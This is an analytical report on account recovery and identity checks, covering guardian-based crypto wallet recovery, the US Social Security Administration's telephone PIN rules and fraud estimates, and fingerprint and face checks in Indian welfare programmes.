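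Buterin advises choosing guardians who live in different cities, ideally different countries, and use different types of wallet. He prefers that they not know each other, so that they cannot easily conspire. The owner should control at least one guardian herself, but no more than two in a 3-of-5 wallet, so that the others can recover the money if she dies. She should test every guardian once a year. This is sound advice, but few people have five trustworthy friends who have never met, and some have nobody to name.

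Buterin also wants guardians to ask a question that only the owner could answer, such as what the two of them ate when they last met. He worries mainly about a thief who breaks into the owner's chat account, identifies the guardians and asks each for approval. He adds that AI deepfakes have made voice and video calls weaker evidence, so guardians should combine a call with a question. AI was not the reason for having guardians, but it has made their job harder.

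A thief may be able to identify guardians without the chat account. Ethereum IPTF says that, by default, anyone can see the list of guardians on the public ledger. The list gives only wallet addresses, but a thief may be able to connect some of them to names. Mishra and colleagues add that if the threshold is public, the thief also knows exactly how many people to compromise. Candide encourages guardians to use new addresses unconnected to their other activity, which they can create for free.

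### Guardian recovery in practice

*I Need this Back, Later!* (Wiese, Weinhold and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest field test. Its 18 participants each gave five secret shares, on paper and plastic key tags, to people they knew and were later asked to collect at least three. Retrieval was practical but could take days or weeks, and paper and tags did not differ significantly. Three of five shares were enough in many cases, but with little margin, so the paper recommends more holders and a higher threshold. The participants were students with nothing at stake, and no one tried to steal from them.

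Research on how people use these systems is scarce. Of the 77 systems that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues surveyed, 56 had prototypes and 28 had formal proofs, but only three had user studies, including Wiese's. The other two tested a key derived from remembered pictures and a wallet that combines several familiar login factors, so neither involved guardians. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues also conclude that recovery always shifts trust from one place to another, and that mechanisms that help owners regain access can often be abused. Collusion comes up in 22 of the 77 systems and coercion in eight, which they consider an undercount.

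A software error can be as dangerous to a wallet's owner as a dishonest guardian. OpenZeppelin's *Argent vulnerability report* (2020) describes a flaw in how Argent calculated the number of approvals needed for a recovery. The contract divided the number of guardians by two and rounded up, which gave zero for a wallet with no guardians. A stranger could therefore start a recovery without any approval and take the wallet 36 hours later. If the owner cancelled in time, the attacker could immediately start again and keep the owner's money locked.

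The flaw put 329 wallets at immediate risk, 74 of which held assets. Argent fixed it within a week, and OpenZeppelin does not report any thefts. Three days after Argent learned of the flaw, only 13 of the wallets had added a guardian. Most owners had little reason to hurry because their wallets were empty, but the response is still a poor sign for a defence that relies on owners reacting within 36 hours.

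Argent claims "zero hacks or security breaches" on its App Store page, but a theft by the owner's friends might not count as either. There seem to be no public figures on such thefts, or on recoveries that failed because guardians did not respond.

Cost has been a more visible problem. Guardian approvals are transactions on Ethereum, and Argent's *Off-chain recovery* reports that as the network became popular, a recovery regularly cost over $100 in fees. An owner with $80 in her wallet would lose money by recovering it. Argent responded with a free method that stores an encrypted copy of the owner's key in her iCloud or Google Drive. Argent keeps the second key needed to decrypt it. To recover the wallet, the owner confirms codes sent by email and text message, then waits 48 hours. If she can't get back into her Apple or Google account, she has to use the guardians and pay the fee.

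Argent's original Ethereum wallet no longer accepts new accounts. The company's product is now called Ready and runs on Starknet, a network built on Ethereum. *Ready Wallet* says the mobile app still uses guardians for recovery.

### Companies as guardians

An owner without enough suitable friends can use a company as a guardian, but the company then has to decide whether the person requesting recovery is its customer. Argent's automated guardian does this by checking an email address and a phone number. Argent acknowledges that if this is the only guardian, a criminal who hijacks the owner's phone number and uses it to get into a poorly protected email account could start a recovery. Criminals often hijack a number by persuading the phone company's staff to move it to a new SIM card, so the wallet's security depends partly on those staff.

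If the owner adds a friend as a second guardian, Argent still requires only one approval, so either the company's guardian or the friend can start a recovery alone. Two guardians must agree only if the owner adds a third.

Other services check identity documents. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, offers Ledger Recover, which uses secret sharing to split the information behind the seed phrase into encrypted fragments held by several companies. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues explain that an identity check releases the fragments and a Ledger device reassembles them. In *0xPass*, a design for a wallet service, Kim and Chelikavada (2024) similarly suggest identity checks for customers who have lost every credential.

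These services can rescue someone who has lost everything except her passport, but they also bring back the false rejections and false acceptances of identity proofing. AI is a direct threat because a convincing fake document or face could release a key that controls someone's savings, and no bank can reverse the payment. A critic in *Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, objects that a wallet with a central guardian is just a company-run wallet, since a government could force the guardian to hand over the money.

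That objection is strongest when the company can act alone. Candide suggests two personal guardians and an email or text-message service as the third, with any two able to approve a recovery. Suppose each friend is reachable 80% of the time, the company recognises the real owner 90% of the time, and an impostor has a 10% chance of fooling any one of them. If these outcomes are independent, the owner recovers her wallet 92.8% of the time and the impostor gets two approvals 2.8% of the time. With the company alone, the figures would be 90% and 10%. A government that took control of the company's guardian would still need approval from one of her friends.

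## The US Social Security Administration's limits on telephone identity checks

People who live on Social Security have to accept whatever identity check the government sets, unlike the owner of a guardian wallet, who chooses who can approve her recovery. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to more than 70 million people, mostly by direct deposit. Beneficiaries who change banks have to tell the agency where to send the money, and a thief who can pass as one of them can redirect the payments. Until spring 2025, beneficiaries could make the change by phone by answering questions about their records. Staff who doubted a caller could ask more questions from an approved list.

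### How the rules changed

The Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services*, issued on 12 March 2025, announced that people could no longer change their bank details by phone, but that all other phone services would stay the same. Six days later, the Social Security Administration (2025) announced stricter checks for new benefit claims too. It then changed its policy several times, mostly on claims.

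| Date | New benefit claims | Changes of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | By phone, as before | Online or at an office |
| 18 March 2025 | Identity check online or at an office | Online or at an office |
| 26 March 2025 | By phone for disability benefits, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income (SSI); identity check online or at an office for retirement, survivors' and family benefits | Online or at an office, from 14 April |
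| Mid-April 2025 | By phone, unless software flags the claim as suspicious | Online or at an office |
| 28 April 2025 | No change | By phone again, with a PIN from an online account |
| March 2026 | By phone, apart from a few flagged claims | By phone with a PIN |

The Social Security Administration had a sensible reason to treat disability, Medicare and SSI claims differently. Its *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) explains that staff have several chances to check an applicant's identity while deciding these claims. A change of bank details, by contrast, can redirect the next payment after a single contact. CityView reported that in April the agency let people make the remaining claims by phone too, and that only applicants its new fraud software flagged had to visit an office.

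In July 2025 the agency planned to require the PIN for four more phone services: changing an address, checking a claim, and getting a tax statement or a letter confirming benefits. It estimated that 3.4 million people would decline to use the PIN and go to an office instead, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud*. The agency dropped the plan within two weeks, so the estimate does not apply to the current rule.

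The retreat caused more confusion. Government Executive's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* reports that a filing of 31 July described the PIN as optional even for bank changes, while internal instructions still told staff to demand it. "They change their mind daily," said the president of the union that represents office staff. The latest statement of the rule, the Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice of 31 March 2026, confirms that callers need the PIN to change their bank details and that the stricter check has applied only to those changes since at least July 2025. The notice was part of an application to the White House budget office to renew the PIN process. The Social Security Administration's *mySocial Security* filing record shows no decision on the application.

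### How a caller gets the PIN

Under the March 2026 notice, a phone request works as follows.

1. The caller tells the automated phone system that she wants to change her bank details. It tells her that she needs a code from her online account and puts her in a queue for a call back. She can update the number for the agency to ring.
2. An employee calls her, after about six minutes on average, and asks whether she has an online account with the agency.
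3. If she has one, the employee reads out or sends a link. She logs in with 2FA.
4. She presses a button and gets an eight-digit PIN, which is valid for three hours.
5. She reads the PIN to the employee, who types it in. If it matches, the employee changes her bank details. If it doesn't, she can generate another and try again.

A caller without an online account cannot get a PIN, because only the account can generate one. The employee tells her to make the change online, ask her bank to do it or book an office visit, and the call ends. To make the change online, she first needs to open an account. This means signing up with the government's Login.gov or the company ID.me, then uploading an identity document and taking a selfie. The agency says its staff can help with this, but they cannot take the selfie for her.

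The PIN therefore proves that a caller can log in, so it is of little use to someone who is phoning because she can't. It does help people who can log in but want an employee to guide them, or who can't change their bank details online. Government Executive reports that many beneficiaries, but not all, can make that change online.

The Social Security Administration already had a tool that could have served callers without an account. Staff took the caller's address or mobile number, checked it against the agency's records and those of the credit bureau Experian, and sent a code there by post or text message. The agency rejected this method in its *Emergency Supporting Statement* because a criminal might get his own phone number added to the victim's Experian record. That is a good argument against text messages but a weaker one against a letter to an address the agency has used for years.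 The federal standard for account recovery allows codes by post. A thief could change the address first, since the agency still accepts answers to knowledge questions for address changes. The agency would therefore have to wait a few weeks before sending codes to a new address. When members of the public suggested sending PINs by post, the agency replied that it was still exploring other options.

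The PIN is also vulnerable to impersonation. Companies tell customers never to read a login code to someone who calls them, but the agency calls people and asks for one. It told a critic that the PIN screen warns users to share the number only with the employee they are speaking to, but that warning offers little protection against a criminal who poses as the employee. He could guide the victim through generating a PIN and then use it when the real agency called him back.

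### What the fraud figures show

The Social Security Administration's *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* (2025) says the agency limited telephone identity checks because criminals use personal information, often from the dark web, to get past "antiquated knowledge-based questions". The March 2026 notice gives much the same reason. Neither mentions deepfakes or cloned voices, and an impostor would not need them to answer the questions, just as they would not need them at a company help desk. The new check may be more exposed to AI than the old one, because a forged document and face could help a criminal open an online account in someone else's name.

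Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner in early 2025, estimated that direct-deposit fraud cost over $100 million a year. The agency linked about 40% of this fraud to phone calls, which would be about $40 million a year if those cases involved typical amounts. The other 60% came through channels such as the online service and the offices, where the agency now sends callers who have no PIN. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research institute that opposes the rule, notes that $100 million is about 0.01% of benefits paid.

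The institute also cites a much lower estimate by the agency's inspector general. Between October and December 2023, unauthorised changes made by phone diverted about $2.2 million from roughly 1,197 people, or about $1,840 each. By April 2025 the agency had still not recovered about $2 million of it. At the rate of those three months, about 4,800 people would lose $8.8 million a year, less than a quarter of the loss that Dudek's figure implies. Both estimates could be right, because the agency reports that cases rose sharply during 2023 and 2024, with a growing share by phone, though it does not appear to have published yearly counts. The institute had earlier argued that phone fraud probably affected only hundreds of people a year, based on an official's estimate of 2,000 victims across all methods, but the inspector general's figure makes that look far too low.

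Fraud in new claims seems to be much rarer. In spring 2025 the agency held phone claims for three days to run them through its fraud software. The software rated only two of more than 110,000 claims as highly likely to be fraudulent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*. The checks slowed retirement claims by 25%, and the agency ended the three-day hold. These results are good evidence against making people claim in person, although the software could have missed a skilled impostor. They have little bearing on changes to bank details, which employees described as a separate problem.

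The agency told Nextgov/FCW that its tools against direct-deposit fraud had saved an estimated $19.9 million. Between 29 March and 26 April 2025, the tools flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers for which someone had requested a change by phone but failed a security measure. Up to 72% of those people did not resubmit the request, which the agency called a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate.

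Some of those who gave up were surely thieves, but honest callers give up too. A widow who fails the check may leave her payments in the old account, ask her bank to make the change, or wait until her son can drive her to an office. Four weeks may also be too short to see who comes back. The 72% is about 14,400 people, while the inspector general's estimate implies about 400 successful thefts by phone a month. Thieves fail many times for each success, so this gap doesn't prove that most of the 14,400 were honest. But at $1,840 a theft, saving $19.9 million would mean preventing about 10,800 thefts, or more than half of everyone flagged. If the saving covers only those four weeks, the agency probably counted many of those who gave up as thieves.

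In its replies to public comments, the *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, the Social Security Administration says that direct-deposit fraud is now at an all-time low, but it gives no figures. The agency also introduced several controls at around the same time and had announced plans for a service that instantly verifies bank accounts, so the PIN may explain only part of the decline. The agency acknowledges that it did not do a cost-benefit analysis of the PIN.

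Politics also played a part. Elon Musk, President Trump and Vice President Vance had repeated false claims about Social Security fraud before the agency tightened its phone rules. But the inspector general had recommended better controls on bank changes in 2012, and data leaks have since made personal questions easier to answer. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices* therefore goes too far in calling the false claims the only apparent reason for the rule on bank changes. Cost-cutting is a poor explanation for a rule that moves people from the phone to offices. But the agency was also planning to cut 7,000 employees, which left its offices less able to handle the visits.

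### How many people the PIN diverts

The March 2026 notice estimates what will happen over a year to people who want to change their bank details, and values their time at $23.47 an hour.

| Group | People | Minutes on the task | Minutes waiting | Value of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the PIN by phone | 528,626 | 5 | 6 | $2.3 million |
| Try the PIN by phone and fail | 26,343 | 4 | 6 | $0.1 million |
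| Use the PIN at an office because they have no identity document with them | 395 | 5 | 23 | $4,318 |
| Drop out and use another method | 2,084,532 | 9 | 23 | $26.1 million |
| Total | 2,639,896 | | | $28.5 million |

The agency thus expects about 79% of these people to drop out of the PIN process and 20% to complete it by phone. In April 2025 it had expected half of callers to do so by phone. Even 20% may be optimistic, because in the first seven weeks people used the PIN successfully just over 24,000 times, a rate of about 180,000 a year. The agency has since added the call-back queue and trained staff for it, which may have raised the rate.

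The agency's documents are inconsistent about where the 2.1 million people will go. The table in the notice lists them as using an "alternate method", which could be the website, a bank or an office. In its replies to comments, the agency says that they will visit an office, and the $26.1 million figure includes the average office wait for every one of them. The number of extra office visits could therefore be anywhere from a small share of 2.1 million to nearly all of it.

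The $28.5 million does not include travel. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for my Social Security* says the agency already counts travel under a different set of paperwork and does not want to count it twice. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replies that this would not be double counting, because people who changed their bank details by phone did not have to travel before. The Center is right unless the other paperwork includes these trips, and that paperwork covers creating online accounts, not changing bank details.

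### An example that includes travel

This example adds 45 minutes for everyone who visits an office, based on the institute's estimate of the average time older people need to drive to the nearest one and back. It keeps the agency's hourly rate. People who use a bank or the website instead still spend nine minutes on the task, but the example removes the 23-minute office wait that the agency counted for them.

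| Share of the 2.1 million who visit an office | Travel added | Office waiting removed | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $36.7 million | $0 | $65.2 million |
| 50% | $18.3 million | $9.4 million | $37.4 million |
| 25% | $9.2 million | $14.1 million | $23.6 million |

The new total is higher than the agency's if more than about a third of these people (23/68) visit an office. It leaves out petrol, bus fares and the time of relatives who drive. But both totals include time people would have spent on the phone under the old rules, so neither is the extra cost of the PIN. The agency expects to spend another $14.5 million on staff and software. It first reported $1.17 billion, which it later called a calculation error.

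If the PIN prevented every theft by phone, it would divert about 435 people for each theft prevented on the inspector general's figures, or about 96 if thieves take $40 million a year by phone. Most of them would lose an hour or so, whereas a theft victim loses about a month's income and may be unable to pay the rent while the agency sorts it out. The rule is fairly easy to defend at 96 to 1, but at 435 to 1 it is reasonable only if most people can use a bank or the website and those who can't do either have some way to avoid the trip.

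### Who cannot easily go online or travel

According to figures cited by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, about 3 in 10 Americans over 65 have no broadband at home and 1 in 10 never use the internet. About 4 in 10 have no smartphone, though that figure dates from around 2022 and is probably lower now. Among people aged 70 and over, 13% have no driving licence, the document many would show at an office.

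Half of older people face a round trip of at least 33 minutes by car to a Social Security office, and 13.5 million face more than an hour, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel*. Axios' *As Social Security services are cut back* (2025) reports that nearly 6 million face a round trip of more than 46.6 miles. The agency's summary of public comments gives this as 6 million people living more than 45 minutes away, which confuses miles with minutes and makes the typical journey sound longer than reported.

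Distance is a worse obstacle for people who cannot drive. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits* estimates that over 6 million older people don't drive and nearly 8 million have a medical condition or disability that makes it hard to leave home. Alaska has three offices, and some of its communities have no road to any of them. In North Dakota, 13,000 older people would have to travel more than 180 miles round trip to reach an office. These groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together, and they leave out younger disabled people who also depend on the agency.

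The agency and advocates also disagree about how easily people can get help at its offices. The agency says that people can change their bank details there without an appointment, and that the average wait in February 2026 was 23 minutes. Advocates told the agency that one client in Texas waited two months for an appointment, and that staff turned others away for not having one.

People often change banks at a bad time. Commenters gave the examples of a widow whose husband had managed their money, a sick man moving to live near a relative, and a woman whose bank account had been broken into. Some people also have to change how they are paid because the government began phasing out paper cheques in most cases on 30 September 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Transitions to Electronic Payments* (2025). The agency was issuing fewer than 250,000 cheques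 a month, but the people who still received them may well be among those least comfortable with online accounts.

For many people, the best way to avoid the PIN is to have their bank send the new details to the agency electronically, which requires neither an online account with the agency nor a visit to its office. But banks don't have to offer this service, according to the Social Security Administration's *Direct Deposit Information for All Types of Interviews* (2025), part of its staff manual. Under the manual, a beneficiary whose record carries a fraud-prevention block must also make the change in person, so identity theft victims with such a block have the fewest options. Bracken (2026) reports in *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law* that a law signed in October 2026 directs the agency to give people with compromised Social Security numbers a single point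 of contact. That should spare victims from explaining their case repeatedly, but those with a block will still have to make the change in person.

The woman who lost her bag would have trouble with almost every route. Without her phone she may be unable to log in and generate a PIN, and without her driving licence she has nothing to show at the office. Staff would give her another appointment and remind her to bring documents. A federal regulation lets people who request their records in person certify their identity in writing if they have no papers. The agency told a commenter that this is only an exception, and that staff may tell people to fetch their documents first.

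### The dire-need exception

The agency kept one manual override for callers who can neither use the PIN nor reach an office because of what it calls "severe restrictions". In March 2025 its examples were people with a terminal illness and prisoners about to be released. It later added people it has banned from its offices. Internal instructions that Government Executive described in August 2025 also covered people who live too far away, and the agency has since told commenters that nursing home residents might qualify.

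An employee interviews the caller by phone and fills in a form called a Special Determination. If a manager reads and approves the form, the caller answers the old knowledge questions and the employee changes the caller's bank details. The whole conversation takes about five minutes on average. The caller needs an employee willing to start the form and a manager willing to approve it. The agency says it judges each case individually.

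She may also need to know that the exception exists. Under the published procedure, staff offer a caller with no online account the website, the bank or an office visit, and then end the call. The procedure does not include asking whether she can travel. The agency's April 2025 public guidance includes a question about exceptions to proving identity in person, but the answer mentions only the online account, the PIN and the bank. Callers with a legal aid lawyer are more likely to hear of the exception than those who live alone, who may need it more.

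The agency projects that it will grant about 89,000 exceptions a year, one for every 23 people who drop out of the PIN process. The table in the March 2026 notice omits these exceptions. In 2025, Biometric Update's *Social Security admin eases phone ID verification rules but confusion persists* called the exception rare. There seem to be no published counts of the requests managers have granted or refused.

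A rough calculation suggests that the projection of 89,000 is about the right scale, but only if staff offer the exception to people who don't ask for it. Before the change, the agency handled about 3.9 million phone requests a year for 71.6 million beneficiaries, or about 5 for every 100 people. If the 8 million older people who have difficulty travelling called at that rate, they would make about 430,000 requests a year. Between 10% of them (the share of older people who never use the internet) and 40% (the share without a smartphone) might be unable to get a PIN. That is 43,000 to 173,000 people, some of whom could use their bank instead.

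Each exception relies on the same questions that the agency considers too easy for criminals to answer. Judging from the inspector general's figures, about 1 in 800 phone changes under the old rules was a theft. At that rate, 89,000 exceptions would let through about 110 thefts a year, worth roughly $200,000. The real number could be higher, because an impostor who cannot get a PIN may claim to be terminally ill instead. Even ten times as many thefts would cost about $2 million, a small part of either estimate of phone fraud. The agency could reduce the risk further by calling back on a number it has held for years, or by sending a letter to the beneficiary's old address and waiting a week before it moves the money. The manager would need permission to waive the wait, because a dying beneficiary may not have a week.

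## Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand, India

The state of Jharkhand in eastern India began checking fingerprints at its ration shops in 2016 without a working equivalent of the Social Security Administration's dire-need exception, so a family that could not pass the check might go without subsidised grain that month. The government wanted to reduce corruption, and AI impersonation played no part. The state let three economists randomise where the checks began, and their experiment is the best available measurement of how many eligible people a strict identity check excludes when it has no effective manual override.

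### From paper cards to fingerprints

India's ration system, the Public Distribution System, serves about 800 million people. A household with a ration card can buy 5 kg of grain per member each month from a licensed shop, for 80% to 90% less than the market price. In Jharkhand the average household's entitlement was worth 595 rupees a month, or 14% of the rural poverty line.

A dealer who diverts this grain to the open market can sell it for several times the ration price. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that 42% of the country's ration grain did not reach the households it was meant for in 2011–12. Under the old rules in Jharkhand, any family member could bring the paper card to the family's assigned shop, and the dealer recorded the sale in a ledger that officials rarely checked. Neighbours sometimes collected for people who could not come. The loose checks that allowed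 this also let a dealer claim to have served someone who had received nothing.

The replacement relied on Aadhaar, a national identity scheme launched in 2009. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph in a central database. Jharkhand told families to link their Aadhaar numbers to their ration cards and gave each dealer a machine. In most shops, the machine worked as follows.

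1. The dealer enters the ration card number.
2. The machine lists the family members whose Aadhaar numbers are linked to the card.
3. The dealer selects the person at the counter, who puts a finger on the scanner.
4. The machine checks the fingerprint against the central database.
5. After three failures, the person can ask for a one-time password by text message.

The password was the only official fallback. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, report that few people on rations had a dependable phone number linked to Aadhaar. The password was no use to a family with no linked members, because the list in step 2 would be empty. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that governments could require Aadhaar for welfare but needed fallbacks for people it would exclude.

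### What the experiment found

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) describe the experiment in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, which *The Review of Economics and Statistics* published in 2025. They randomly divided 132 sub-districts, averaging 96,000 people each, into 87 that received the machines early and 45 that waited. They compared government records of grain deliveries with repeated surveys of 3,840 ration beneficiaries to measure leakage, the gap between what the government sent and what families received.

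By early 2017, 91% of households in the early areas said their shop checked identities by machine, compared with 6% elsewhere. Leakage was about 20% without the machines and did not fall with them. The state was still sending every shop its full allocation, whatever the machines recorded.

The checks made rations harder to collect. The average cost of collecting them, counting time and fares, rose by 17%, from 41 to 48 rupees a month. Wasted trips rose from about one every eight months to one every four. Families were also less free to send whoever could be spared from work.

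The average family received about as much food as before, but a few families received much less. The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which would be about 300,000 people if the result also holds in similar districts outside the experiment. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the result is much clearer for the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number when the study began. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, from roughly 20% to 30%, which is enough to account for the whole increase. These households were also poorer and less educated than the linked ones.

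The effects were no worse in places with weak phone coverage, which critics had feared would cause the most trouble. Most of the false rejections therefore came from an unfinished administrative step, unrelated to whether the person at the counter was genuine.

The checks also had little impersonation to prevent. Muralidharan and colleagues confirmed that 1.5% of the sampled cards belonged to "ghosts", or households that did not exist, and could not classify another 1.5%. A perfect check could therefore have removed at most 3% of cards as ghosts, slightly more than the 2.4% of households that lost their food.

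The state nevertheless treated a missing link as a sign of fraud. Between October 2016 and May 2018 it deleted 144,161 cards in the study districts, 6% of the total, and unlinked cards were far more likely to be deleted. About 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households. The state cancelled the card of Santoshi Kumari's family. Santoshi, who was 11, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

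### The cut in grain supplies

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send, a policy called reconciliation. If the records showed unsold grain in a shop, the state subtracted it from the next delivery.

Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks a month and hands out 85. After eight months the records show 120 unsold sacks, so the state sends nothing the following month. If the sacks are still in the storeroom, nobody goes short. If the dealer has been secretly selling the other 15 each month, the shop is empty and he can pass the shortage on to his customers.

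In the areas where the fingerprint machines had been running for 11 months, the value of grain deliveries fell by 37% in the first month, and families bore about a third of the cut. Where the records covered only two months, deliveries fell by 19% and families bore 22% of the cut.

| | Fingerprint checks alone | Cut in grain supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2016 in the early areas | July 2017 everywhere |
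| Main evidence | Randomised comparison | Change from the earlier trend |
| Leakage | No measurable fall | Fell while the policy lasted |
| Additional people who received nothing | About 0.3 million | 1.2 to 1.7 million |

The estimate ranges from 1.2 to 1.7 million, depending on when districts outside the experiment are assumed to have received their machines. Identity checks can't be blamed for the whole figure, because the state could have cut deliveries using some other record of sales.

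The two policies did interact, though. In a critique on the website Ideas for India, Drèze, Khera and Anmol Somanchi give the example of a widow whose worn fingerprints the scanner cannot read. Before reconciliation, a kind dealer could unofficially override the failed scan and give her rice anyway, because the state would replace it. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a recorded sale was deducted from his next delivery.

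Dealers and customers disliked the policy, and the state suspended it after four months, then brought it back in August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on the decision to hold dealers responsible for months of old stock. They estimate that starting every shop at zero would have reduced leakage by 13.4% of the value of deliveries without hurting families. This estimate is plausible, but the state did not try that policy.

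### Why Andhra Pradesh is a limited comparison

The same economists had already studied biometric payments in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, with much better results. The government there used fingerprint smartcards to pay pensions and wages from a public employment programme. Leakage fell, more of the money reached its intended recipients, and the study found no harm to them. In Andhra Pradesh, 93% of people asked about the reforms approved of them, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

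Andhra Pradesh had generous manual overrides. If a scanner failed, staff could collect a fingerprint on paper or have a trusted local official verify the payment. Two years after the cards arrived, fewer than half of payments went through a biometric check. In Jharkhand, biometric checks covered more than 90% of households in about six months.

It is tempting to credit the overrides for the difference, and Muralidharan and colleagues do give them some of the credit. But the programmes also differed in other ways that could have produced the same contrast:

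- Andhra Pradesh introduced its cards over several years, so people had time to enrol.
- Its agents paid out cash, while Jharkhand's dealers handled grain that they could sell for a profit.
- Much of the stolen money in Andhra Pradesh had gone to ghosts or to people who had not done the work, which a fingerprint check can stop. Ghosts were rare in Jharkhand.
- Andhra Pradesh passed the savings on to beneficiaries, while Jharkhand's government kept them.

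Each experiment compared areas that changed early with areas that changed later in the same state, so it measured the combined effect of a whole package of changes. Comparing results across the experiments therefore cannot isolate the effect of the override. To do that, a state would have to introduce the same check everywhere and randomise which shops offered an override.

Still, an override would probably have helped in Jharkhand, because the harm was concentrated among families whose names the machine could not display. A paper procedure could have served them while they sorted out the link. It would have mattered a great deal who operated it. Unlike a support agent, who gains nothing by turning an owner away, a ration dealer can sell the food of anyone he refuses. With an unchecked override, he could also invent customers. Involving a second official, as Andhra Pradesh sometimes did,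 limits both kinds of cheating but takes up that official's time.

### The dispute over the savings

Drèze, Khera and others surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017 and concluded that the fingerprint checks had caused "pain without gain", which the experiment largely confirmed. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accepted that the checks had excluded people but objected to the claim that leakage had gone down. In their view, the state had temporarily recovered grain stolen earlier, partly at the expense of cardholders, through a policy that collapsed within four months. On their reading of the estimates, leakage was above its previous trend by the fourth month. They also complained that newspaper articles and tweets about the study gave the impression that the randomised experiment had demonstrated the fall in leakage.

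In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan and his co-authors conceded that they should have told the public which results were experimental, but they defended the result with three pieces of evidence. Supplies of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the new policy did not cover, showed no sudden drop in July 2017. The fall in grain was larger in areas randomly assigned to get the machines earlier. Dealers in those areas had expected the going bribe for a shop licence to drop by 72%, presumably because they foresaw less opportunity to steal.

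In a closing comment under the same title, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) replied that this missed their main point, which was to question whether the study contained any convincing evidence of a *sustained* fall in leakage. They also thought the other side still had no clear solution to exclusion.

The reply makes a strong case that leakage fell for a time. But the critics are right that four months, during which the state enforced the policy less and less strictly, are not enough to show what the policy would achieve over several years. Both sides accept the estimates of exclusion, and neither argument changes them.

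They also disagree about the remedy. Drèze and colleagues prefer smartcards, which don't need a live connection to a central database. Muralidharan and colleagues think the government's priorities mattered more than the technology, because the checks did no more damage where connections were poor. The second view fits the Jharkhand data better, since smartcards would also have excluded families who had not yet received one, unless the state gave them another way to collect their rations.

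### Exceptions at ration shops today

A parliamentary committee found that 99.8% of ration cards and 99.3% of beneficiaries now have a linked Aadhaar number, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). The remaining 0.7% of beneficiaries would still be about 5.6 million people. The committee also found that biometric checks keep failing for elderly people and manual labourers, and called for reliable alternatives.

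The fallback when a fingerprint check fails depends on where a person lives. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that one district offers iris scans at all 471 of its ration shops to people whose fingerprints do not work, but that anyone who has had a lens put in their eye since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record first. In Uttar Pradesh's Kushinagar district, people who fail both the fingerprint and the iris check can use a one-time password, according to Jagran.

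Password checks depend on the phone that receives the password. *Aadhaar Enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) found that they failed 18% of the time, compared with 2% for iris scans and 0.5% for fingerprints. Delhi's fallback was therefore far less reliable than the check it was meant to back up, though people who resort to passwords may also be the ones with outdated records.

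Delhi later adopted an exception that doesn't require the person entitled to the food to have a working fingerprint or phone. *Biometric hardware failures prompt Delhi government to change rations collection rules*, from Biometric Update, describes an order that let some households nominate a substitute to collect their rations. It covered households whose members were all too old, too young or too ill to go to the shop, and those whose fingerprints failed despite a correct link. As with a recovery contact, this helps only people who have someone to ask, and the substitute had to be registered at the same shop.

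Families can also lose their ration card. The central government has asked states to verify every beneficiary through e-KYC, which checks the person's biometrics and then compares their Aadhaar details with the ration card. India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion* reports that the state of Odisha "temporarily suspended" rice for over 2 million eligible people who had not completed e-KYC. Star of Mysore's *Ration card e-KYC* (2026) reports that people in Mysuru were queuing at an Aadhaar centre from 7 a.m. shortly before a September deadline.

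The central government then announced that it would disable 15.8 million inactive cards from October, with three months for holders to reactivate them through e-KYC (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October*, 2026). A card may be inactive because its holder never existed, has died, has moved away for work, or gave up going to the shop after her fingerprints stopped working. In that last case, she has to pass another biometric check to get the card back.

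### Face checks for pensions and mothers' food

Indian agencies increasingly use face recognition where fingerprints fail. Pensioners in Rajasthan have to prove once a year that they are still alive. A postman used to bring the pension in cash, and a thumbprint on paper served as the annual proof. The check is now digital, and since 2023 pensioners have been able to complete it with a phone camera and software that compares their face with their Aadhaar photograph.

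Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) reports, using figures from the state's data centre, that about 76% of fingerprint requests but only 69% of face requests succeeded from January to April 2025. These percentages are of attempts, not people, and many pensioners got through after several tries. One-time passwords succeeded more than 90% of the time, but pension officials distrust them because relatives could keep using a dead pensioner's phone.

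Impersonation was one reason for this change. An official said that fingerprint cloning had become rampant even in rural areas, and a report co-written by the agency that runs Aadhaar named "biometric spoofing" as a key reason to switch to checking faces. Worn fingers and the cost of scanners were others. The fraud in these accounts involved copied fingerprints, an older method than AI-generated faces. The app asks people to blink so that nobody can use a still photograph.

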